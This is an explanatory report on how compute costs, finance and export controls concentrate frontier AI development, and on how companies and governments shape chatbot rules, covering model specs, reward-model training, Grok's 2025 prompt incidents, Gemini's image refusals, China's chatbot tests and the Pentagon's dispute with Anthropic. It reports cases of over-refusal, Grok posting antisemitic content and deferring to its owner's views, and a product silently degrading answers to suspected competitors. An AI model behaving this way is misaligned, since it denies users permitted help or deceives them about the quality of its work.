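The buildings have similar backing. The developers of five sites borrowed $15.2 billion against the rent that Fluidstack, a cloud company, will pay for them. Anthropic will pay Fluidstack, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults. At one site, Lake Mariner, the initial lease runs for ten years, and Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer.

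Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That is persuasive for Anthropic, but less so for a newcomer. Broadcom and Google accepted the risk because they gain when Anthropic uses more TPUs, and another developer would have to find suppliers with the same interest in its success. The cloud owners are also stretching their own finances. *The finances of AI* reported in June that capital spending by the five largest was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

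Cloud owners have also bought shares in developers that rent from them. Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI by 2024, while Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon both invested in Anthropic. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a developer that must spend its investor's money in that investor's data centres cannot bargain over the price of compute. This argument is weaker when the developer rents from several suppliers, as Anthropic does. But Google is Anthropic's investor, supplier, guarantor and competitor. The terms that Epoch AI describes cover payments and collateral, not what Claude may say, but a company with that many roles could put pressure on Anthropic without any clause about guardrails.

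### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Korinek and Vipra begin their argument about market structure with the difference between fixed and variable costs. A developer pays once to train a model, pays less to adapt it to each use, and pays less still to answer each request. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of requests and v the cost of answering one, the average cost of a request is F/q + v. The developer with the most customers therefore has the lowest average cost. A developer can also spread F over many uses, since the same model can edit text and check code.

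A second formula, which is not theirs, shows what this means for the number of firms. Suppose n equal firms share a market that yields M dollars a year after the cost of answering requests, and each spends F a year on research and training. They can all cover their costs only if

n ≤ M/F

If the market is worth $60 billion and each firm spends $10 billion on training, the market can support six firms. If training costs triple while the market only doubles, it can support four. If the market quadruples instead, it can support eight. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought rising training costs were pushing the market towards fewer firms, but they could not tell whether those costs or the market would grow faster.

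Price competition makes the problem worse by reducing developers' margins. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compared this with the early years of online platforms, when many firms accepted losses in the hope of outlasting their competitors. The firms that survived could then charge monopoly prices.

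Korinek and Vipra argued that the comparison between AI labs and digital platforms holds only in part. A social network is worth more to its users when their friends join, but one ChatGPT user gains little from another. Users' habits still protect a leading lab, as do the data they generate, although a lagging firm may catch up if each extra batch of data adds less than the last. Korinek and Vipra also identified an effect that platforms never had. A lab with better models can use them to write code and do research, and so build its next model faster than its rivals.

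Marciniak describes a cycle in which compute enables better models, which attract customers whose spending pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, which gave lenders more reason to lend to it and the company more money to commit to chips. This growth fits the cycle, but a better product or a wider market, rather than more compute, could have caused it.

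The evidence since 2024 partly contradicts the prediction of fewer firms. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also found that the number of developers offering the best available model at some price rose from two to eight in three years. The same OECD brief nevertheless calls the market highly oligopolistic and predicts that the risks from scarce inputs and vertical integration (one company working at several stages of the supply chain) will grow. A cheap model can be the best at its price without matching the strongest model, so the second count is better evidence of competition in general than of who can train at the frontier.

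Running models has also turned out to cost more than the argument assumed. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute for serving users. A high v weakens the advantage of spreading F over more customers, but it creates another barrier because every new customer needs chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while capacity to supply it grew three- to fourfold.

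Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked third on a widely used leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough money could reach the frontier. Very few people and companies can spend that much, and the amount required has since risen.

### Export controls

The United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and loosened them somewhat later that year. Its policy on a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, requires proof that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The United States and several allies also restrict exports of lithography machines and high-bandwidth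 memory, so China cannot easily make equivalent chips itself.

Chinese companies have responded to export controls in several ways. Huawei's own AI chips, built through a separate supply chain, made up roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Chinese buyers reportedly stockpiled memory in late 2024, before new controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

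Chinese developers can also rent chips instead of buying them. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all its research compute and Z.ai appears to rent most of what it uses. Export controls therefore affect these two developers mainly by limiting which chips cloud companies can offer them.

Export controls explain only part of the gap between Chinese and American developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly 35 times what MiniMax spent in the year to September 2025. *The finances of AI* also reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even with unrestricted access to chips, they could not have bought as many as the American firms out of that revenue. The effects of export controls and low revenue are hard to separate, because a company short of chips can serve fewer customers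 and therefore earns less.

Governments also use subsidies. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion for semiconductors in the American CHIPS Act of 2022, €43 billion in the European equivalent and a Chinese state fund of $47.5 billion. A state that wants its own frontier models still needs the whole supply chain, from lithography to power lines, or suppliers that will not cut it off. China has in turn restricted gallium exports, requiring licences in 2023 and banning sales to the United States in 2024.

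### Universities and outside scrutiny

Universities face the same costs without customers to cover them. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic-only teams had become less common in compute-intensive fields, especially research on large general-purpose models. They warned that influential systems would receive less independent scrutiny as a result. The finding is a correlation, and high industry salaries would produce a similar pattern. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

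The effect on scrutiny depends on what a researcher wants to find out. The Oversight Board could test ten commercial models for political refusals because sending prompts is cheap. To determine whether post-training or the original data caused a refusal, a researcher would ideally retrain the model with one of the two changed. Only the developers can afford to do that with frontier models. Academics can run such experiments on smaller models, but a developer can reply that its own model behaves differently.

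The gap in training has probably widened since 2024. Industry produced nearly 90% of that year's notable models, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford figures that Marciniak cites. The computer scientist Konwinski, who is campaigning for a well-funded research commons, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities are now essentially unable to use the most advanced systems, although their research made those systems possible. The claim is too broad for models that anyone can use for a fee, but more convincing for the training process and for models that developers do not release. However, the performance gap between the best closed models and models that academics can download narrowed substantially on several benchmarks in 2024, so researchers have better models to examine even if they cannot train their own.

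### Cheaper algorithms, distillation and rented chips

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Better algorithms, better chips and competition all contributed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that advanced reasoning was possible without paying the big cloud companies' prices for compute.

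Claims like this often compare a newcomer's final run with a leader's entire budget. That comparison can be very misleading, since Denain and Wu's figures show that the final run may be only a tenth of research compute. Efficiency gains also help the leaders, who can spend the savings on larger models. Improvements in chips alone would halve the cost of the 10²⁷-operation run after two and a half years. But Korinek and Vipra cite a long-run trend in which the compute behind frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year, which would amount to about 34-fold growth over the same period. More efficient algorithms therefore make it much easier to match past frontier models than current ones.

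Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower skip some of the experiments that the leader paid for. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If distillation reduces the need for experiments, followers should use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax's 23% fits this prediction when compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's 12% does not. Excluding its video models also lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, although Denain and Wu caution that this adjustment biases the figure downwards. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

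A distilled model may also pick up its teacher's behavior, possibly including its refusals. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but this is weak evidence of distillation because the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

Distillation works only while the follower can get answers from the leader's model, and the leader can interfere. In mid-2026, according to Konwinski, Anthropic introduced a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after many researchers objected. If the policy had stayed in place, an academic whose work resembled a competitor's could have received worse answers without knowing it.

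Renting gives a newcomer access to chips without the cost of a data centre, and it is how OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier. But small renters are exposed when demand jumps. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, described a rush to rent chips and a 40% rise in H100 prices. A rise of that size would add more than half a billion dollars to the cost of the illustrative training run. A developer with a five-year lease has some protection against such a jump, but to get the lease it must persuade lenders that it will still have customers in five years.

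## How companies set the rules their models follow

The companies that can afford to train a frontier model also write its rules. Anthropic names the main people who wrote Claude's rules, while OpenAI describes its approval process without naming the approvers. Google and Meta have both had to explain rules that the public discovered only when something went wrong. Outsiders trying to learn who made a rule can often find a document and sometimes a department, but they can seldom identify the person responsible.

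### Finding who made a rule

Someone tracing a rule needs its text, its date, the names of the people who approved it, and evidence that it affected the model. Suppose a chatbot built on an OpenAI model argues only one side of the debate over affirmative action. The dated versions of OpenAI's Model Spec show what the default was at the time. If the default was to present both sides, the operator may have changed it in a system prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention the subject, the cause is probably training, and only OpenAI has the training records.

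Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments approve the final text. The company says they often reach consensus, but does not explain who decides when they don't. OpenAI explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it does not announce every change, so readers need to check the version history themselves.

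The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that it had reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept the chain of command and dropped most of the rules about style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help with difficult cases. Easy examples would be little help to someone who wants to know why a model refused a difficult request, such as the flyer about the Thai king.

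OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that the public text might not include every detail, but promised that it was consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intended. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* raises a separate worry that the models OpenAI uses internally could follow a different, unpublished specification.

### Six sets of rules

Developers in several countries now publish model specifications, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one. The documents therefore differ in type as well as content. The table's entries for xAI, Google and Meta describe their rules as of 2025.

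| Developer and main public text | Who writes or approves it | Contested political subjects | Whom the model obeys | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Model Spec | Staff from many departments | Balance by default | OpenAI, then operator, then user | Some detailed policies and system prompts |
| Anthropic: constitution | Two lead authors and many contributors | Even-handed by default | Usually Anthropic, then operator, then user, but Claude may refuse serious wrongs | Some specific guidelines |
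| xAI: system prompts | Unnamed staff | Sources from all sides; "politically incorrect" claims allowed if well supported | xAI's policies, then system prompt, then user | Rules used in training |
| Google: Gemini app guidelines | Unnamed staff | Balance unless the user asks for one side | The user, within Google's policies | Detailed training and filter rules |
| Meta: usage policies and release notes | Legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the internal rules | Both sides of an issue | No full public ranking | Internal content standards |
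| DeepSeek: summary of a risk policy | An ethics committee oversees it | Outside its four risk areas | No ranking among the reported contents | The full policy |

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most about the rules their models follow, and they disagree about how much a model should rely on its own judgment. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean settling moral questions for everyone. A reader can therefore often predict an OpenAI model's answer by finding the highest-ranking instruction that applies.

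*Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company moved away from training Claude on a simple list of rules. Anthropic now explains its reasons at length and wants Claude to apply them with judgement. Claude may refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical, but it must not resist correction or shutdown. On contested subjects, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally keep its own opinions to itself. Outsiders may find it harder to show that Claude broke a rule that requires good judgement.

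Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's constitution* that the document has final authority, so Anthropic's more specific guidelines should not contradict it. It covers only the models Anthropic offers for general use, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the text does not specify who may amend it or who must approve an amendment, so people outside Anthropic know who its main authors are but cannot tell who could overrule them.

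The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the question of how Claude's loyalty to Anthropic will affect users who compare it with competitors. Anthropic has instructed Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, but only tests could show whether Claude follows that instruction.

Reuters obtained a leaked copy of Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages, and reported on it in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info* (Horwitz, 2025). The rules also let the chatbot write statements that demean people because of their race. An outsider who had read only Meta's public policies could not have found these rules. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.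 Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

DeepSeek published its summary on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks the summary covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. None of these concerns what a DeepSeek model will say about Chinese politics, a subject on which Chinese regulators have their own requirements.

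### From a written rule to behaviour

A developer can put a rule in a system prompt, and it takes effect with the next message. Teaching a rule through post-training takes longer. One common method has four steps:

1. Staff or contractors write example answers that follow the rule, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
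4. The developer trains the original model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

How raters interpret a rule matters as much as its wording. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes an early and influential use of this method at OpenAI. The company used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

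*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced many of its human raters with a model that followed written principles. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It then chose the better of two answers, again using a written principle, and those choices trained the reward model. Anthropic still uses a constitution directly in training, as *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

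A reward model usually turns scores into predicted choices with this formula, where r is an answer's score:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose raters choose the refusal over the flyer about the Thai king in 60% of comparisons. The gap between the two scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard version of the method, training that runs to its optimum multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty in step 4. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that refused half the time before training would refuse 98% of the time afterwards. If β is 1, it would refuse 60% of the time.

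The calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a nearly uniform refusal, even though nobody wrote a rule against the flyer. Tracing such a refusal would require the raters' instructions and choices, which developers rarely publish for their products. The calculation is simplified, since real training stops short of the optimum and involves far more than two possible answers.

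Besides the accidental effects of training, OpenAI gives three reasons why its models depart from the Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects within three months, so training may lag behind a new version. No training can cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, if every training example of political satire concerned a Western leader, a model might learn to mock Western leaders rather than to treat all leaders alike. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples.

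### Grok's system prompts in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok would not name Musk when they asked who spread misinformation. According to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, the xAI engineering lead Igor Babuschkin blamed a rogue employee for instructing Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

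The second incident began on 14 May, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its internal policies. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that xAI did not name the person responsible.

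xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each change. It also promised a review that employees could not bypass, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publication gave outsiders a record to compare with Grok's behaviour, although Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its own Claude apps since August 2024.

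Musk had complained for weeks that Grok repeated "legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI itself changed the prompt, telling Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours. The code contained further instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend politically correct people.

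The programmer Simon Willison could not find that sentence in the history of xAI's published prompts, so the public record was incomplete when people most needed it. He recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, since staff were copying prompts to GitHub by hand.

Users found another problem that month in Grok 4, xAI's new model. Before answering some political questions, it searched the internet for Musk's opinions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that it did this when asked about US immigration policy but not when asked about the best type of mango. The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. In a statement on 15 July that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what Musk or xAI, as its maker, thought. xAI added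 an instruction to the prompt for Grok to rely on independent analysis.

These accounts come mostly from xAI, and outsiders could not check who had edited the prompt in February or May. The published prompt did help Willison find a gap in the company's explanation. The prompt could not have explained the searches for Musk's views, because it contained no instruction to look for them.

### Google's pictures of people

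In February 2024, Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to create images of people. Users soon found that it drew German soldiers of 1943 and American founding fathers as people of colour, and that it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google had not told users about any rule that would explain this. On 22 February, it stopped Gemini from creating images of people.

Senior Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world might ask for pictures of football players or someone walking a dog. The purpose of this bias policy was understandable, since image models often reproduce the stereotypes in their training data. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as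 those about a particular historical group. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

If Google had published the first rule, a critic could have asked before the launch how it would affect historical pictures. Publishing the rules would have helped less with the excessive caution, which Google said was unintended. Raghavan's explanation left out the wording of the tuning instructions and the names of those who approved them. Google let some users generate images of people again in August 2024, with a newer image model.

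### Who gets a model

Companies also set rules by choosing their customers, as OpenAI did when it limited its Daybreak cybersecurity programme to approved defenders. A developer can instead weaken the model for everyone. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, deliberately limited its upgraded Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). This limit affects both attackers and the defenders who would use the same skills to test their own networks.

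DeepSeek has to decide before release, because it offers open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The filters on its own service do not travel with the model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each area of risk:

- L1 models are less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can release them after the usual safety tests.
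- L2 models match or exceed that model but fall short of the best models that companies offer only through controlled services. They need extra analysis, strict safeguards and approval.
- L3 models match or exceed those frontier models. DeepSeek will release them only if tests show a sufficient safety margin.

The ethics committee must approve the release of open weights at L2 and above. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal, policy and product, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek tests each planned open-weight model without its service filters, which is sensible because many users will run it that way. The tiers also make DeepSeek's caution depend on what its rivals release. If another developer releases a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model could move from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer.

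A supplier gains when its competitors lose access to its models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf was a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later, Robison (2025) reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI too. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic promised to keep OpenAI's access open for safety tests and comparisons between models. OpenAI's terms also prohibited customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models.

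In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China. Customers can see this kind of cut-off. The policy Konwinski described was harder to challenge because suspected competitors might never have known that Anthropic's product was giving them worse answers. Some customers are powerful enough to contest a company's limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

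### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants roughly matched the US population in age, sex, income and region. On Polis, an online tool for finding agreement, they could vote on other people's statements and add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

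Polis sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers favoured statements that every group supported. They removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded the results as training principles. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's rules. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

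The researchers then trained two small models, one on each set of rules. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. The experiment showed that a developer can train a working model on rules that the public helped write. But the search for agreement left out divisive statements, which concern the subjects where people most want to know who decides. Anthropic also chose the method and the final wording. The lasting effect on its products was small: in 2024 it added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's rules.

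In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world to find out whether they agreed with the rules it had already written in its Model Spec. The participants ranked possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their choices. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then looked for places where the rankings differed. It found broad agreement, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and adopted some of them, mostly as clarifications.

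OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to adopt. They left out one that would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences, because OpenAI thought it could assist large-scale political targeting. The company may have been right, but the decision shows how little power the survey gave its participants. OpenAI also used one of its own models to interpret the Spec, so some apparent disagreements could have come from the model misreading the text.

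### The case for letting companies decide

The companies' first argument is expertise. OpenAI says that people from many departments need to contribute because nobody can keep all of a model's behaviours, its training process and their effects in mind at once. An outside committee might well write a sensible rule that no one could train a model to follow. But knowing how to train a model is different from having the authority to choose its values. OpenAI itself argues that intelligence alone cannot settle ethical trade-offs, and the same could be said of engineering skill. Engineers can work out how often a rule produces refusals, but somebody else could decide how many are acceptable.

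Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI revised its Spec four times between October 2025 and October 2026, which few legislatures could match. Some problems, such as Grok's antisemitic posts, need an even faster response. However, speed is a better reason to let companies fix faults than to let them set the basic ranking of whose instructions count, because that ranking changes slowly. The May incident at xAI also shows that a person who can change a prompt quickly can do so without review.

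A third argument is that a company answers for its model's harm in court and in public, so it wants control over what the model does. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its three goals. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm. But a company that worries mainly about lawsuits will tend to make its model refuse too much, because someone the model injures may sue, while a protester it refuses to help make a flyer usually has no claim.

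The last argument is that companies can compete on their rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has contrasted his company's approach with Anthropic's stricter guardrails, saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. If customers can choose between the two companies, neither company's judgement governs everyone. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade if they had any say. Competition also works poorly when customers cannot compare the rules, as was the case with Meta's internal standards before they leaked.

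The leading companies have also begun to coordinate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin points out that a federal agency supervises that organisation, whereas none would supervise the new body. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, similarly objects that government-backed management of frontier AI could let a small circle of companies write the rules meant to restrain them. The companies' political rules could still differ under shared safety tests, so a customer could find one model that writes the flyer and another that refuses.

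## How governments shape those rules

A government can change what a model refuses by passing a law about the model's answers, putting conditions in its own AI contracts, threatening or punishing the developer, or making a private request. All four can lead to the same refusal, but they leave different evidence.

| Route | How it changes a guardrail | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
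| Content law | The developer trains and filters the model to comply | The law, and sometimes the tests |
| Purchasing terms | The developer changes its model or contract to win a sale | The general policy, but seldom the contract |
| Threats and sanctions | The developer gives way or loses business | The penalty, if officials announce it or the developer sues |
| Informal requests | The developer makes a change that no rule requires | Usually nothing |

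### China's tests for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also prohibit discrimination and obscenity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

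A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, turned these broad phrases into tests that a model can pass or fail. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under core socialist values, and sets minimum results for the developer's assessment:

1. Reviewers read at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, from a bank covering all 31 risks. At least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
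3. Testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. Testers ask at least 300 questions that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5%.

The fourth test prevents a developer from passing by blocking everything political. The model has to discuss China's political system in a way that assessors accept, so the rules affect its answers as well as its refusals.

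The thresholds also give developers a reason to exceed them. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions overall would fail a 300-question sample about four times in ten by chance, while one that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time. A cautious developer will therefore train for more refusals than the standard requires, while trying to avoid refusals on the questions in the fourth test.

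Users have seen the results in DeepSeek's app, which has started to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and then replaced the text with a refusal. This suggests a separate filter. People who run the model on their own computers avoid that filter but still get some refusals and official phrasing, so part of the behaviour must come from training. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The Center works for a rival government, and its comparison cannot separate the effects of the law and of Chinese training data.

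The Interim Measures do not apply to services that are unavailable to the Chinese public. But if a developer trains one model for both China and other markets, any training done to comply with the Measures also affects users abroad. Chinese models accounted for about two-thirds of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

### Two American demands about bias

President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), works through purchasing terms. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

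- *Truth-seeking.* A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality.* A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

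The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. One of its examples of harm is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, a description that matches Google's 2024 image feature. Because the order exempts judgments that users can readily see, a supplier may be able to keep a contested rule by disclosing it. The Office of Management and Budget has since listed the documents that agencies should request.

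Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. It covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. In a December 2025 order, Trump singled out the act, arguing that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides such state laws.

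Colorado's legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The new law, due to start in January 2027, drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It focuses on requirements to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results and give them a chance at human review. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

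A hiring example shows why both governments could claim to want a neutral model. Suppose an employer's model scores 100 applicants from each of two groups and, using one cut-off for everyone, shortlists 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. The employer has treated equal scores equally, but the second group's selection rate is two-thirds of the first's. US agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign of discrimination. Shortlisting 50 from each group would close the gap but require a different cut-off for each. Separate cut-offs discard accurate information if the scores predict job performance equally well for both groups, while a single cut-off preserves past discrimination if the scores reflect it.

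Chatbots raise the same difficulty. A chatbot trying to be neutral about affirmative action might give each side equal space, follow the weight of the research, reflect public opinion or decline to discuss it. Giving each side equal space on whether vaccines cause autism would violate the order's own principle of truth-seeking. If an agency writes "neutral" into a contract without choosing a definition and a test, the supplier has to guess which ones officials will apply.

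### The Pentagon's demand

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began over purchasing terms and ended in sanctions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical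 means of enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

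Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. Invoking the Act would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

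On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different law, and the difference between the laws determined much of what happened next.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation |
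| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology in the department's purchases more broadly |
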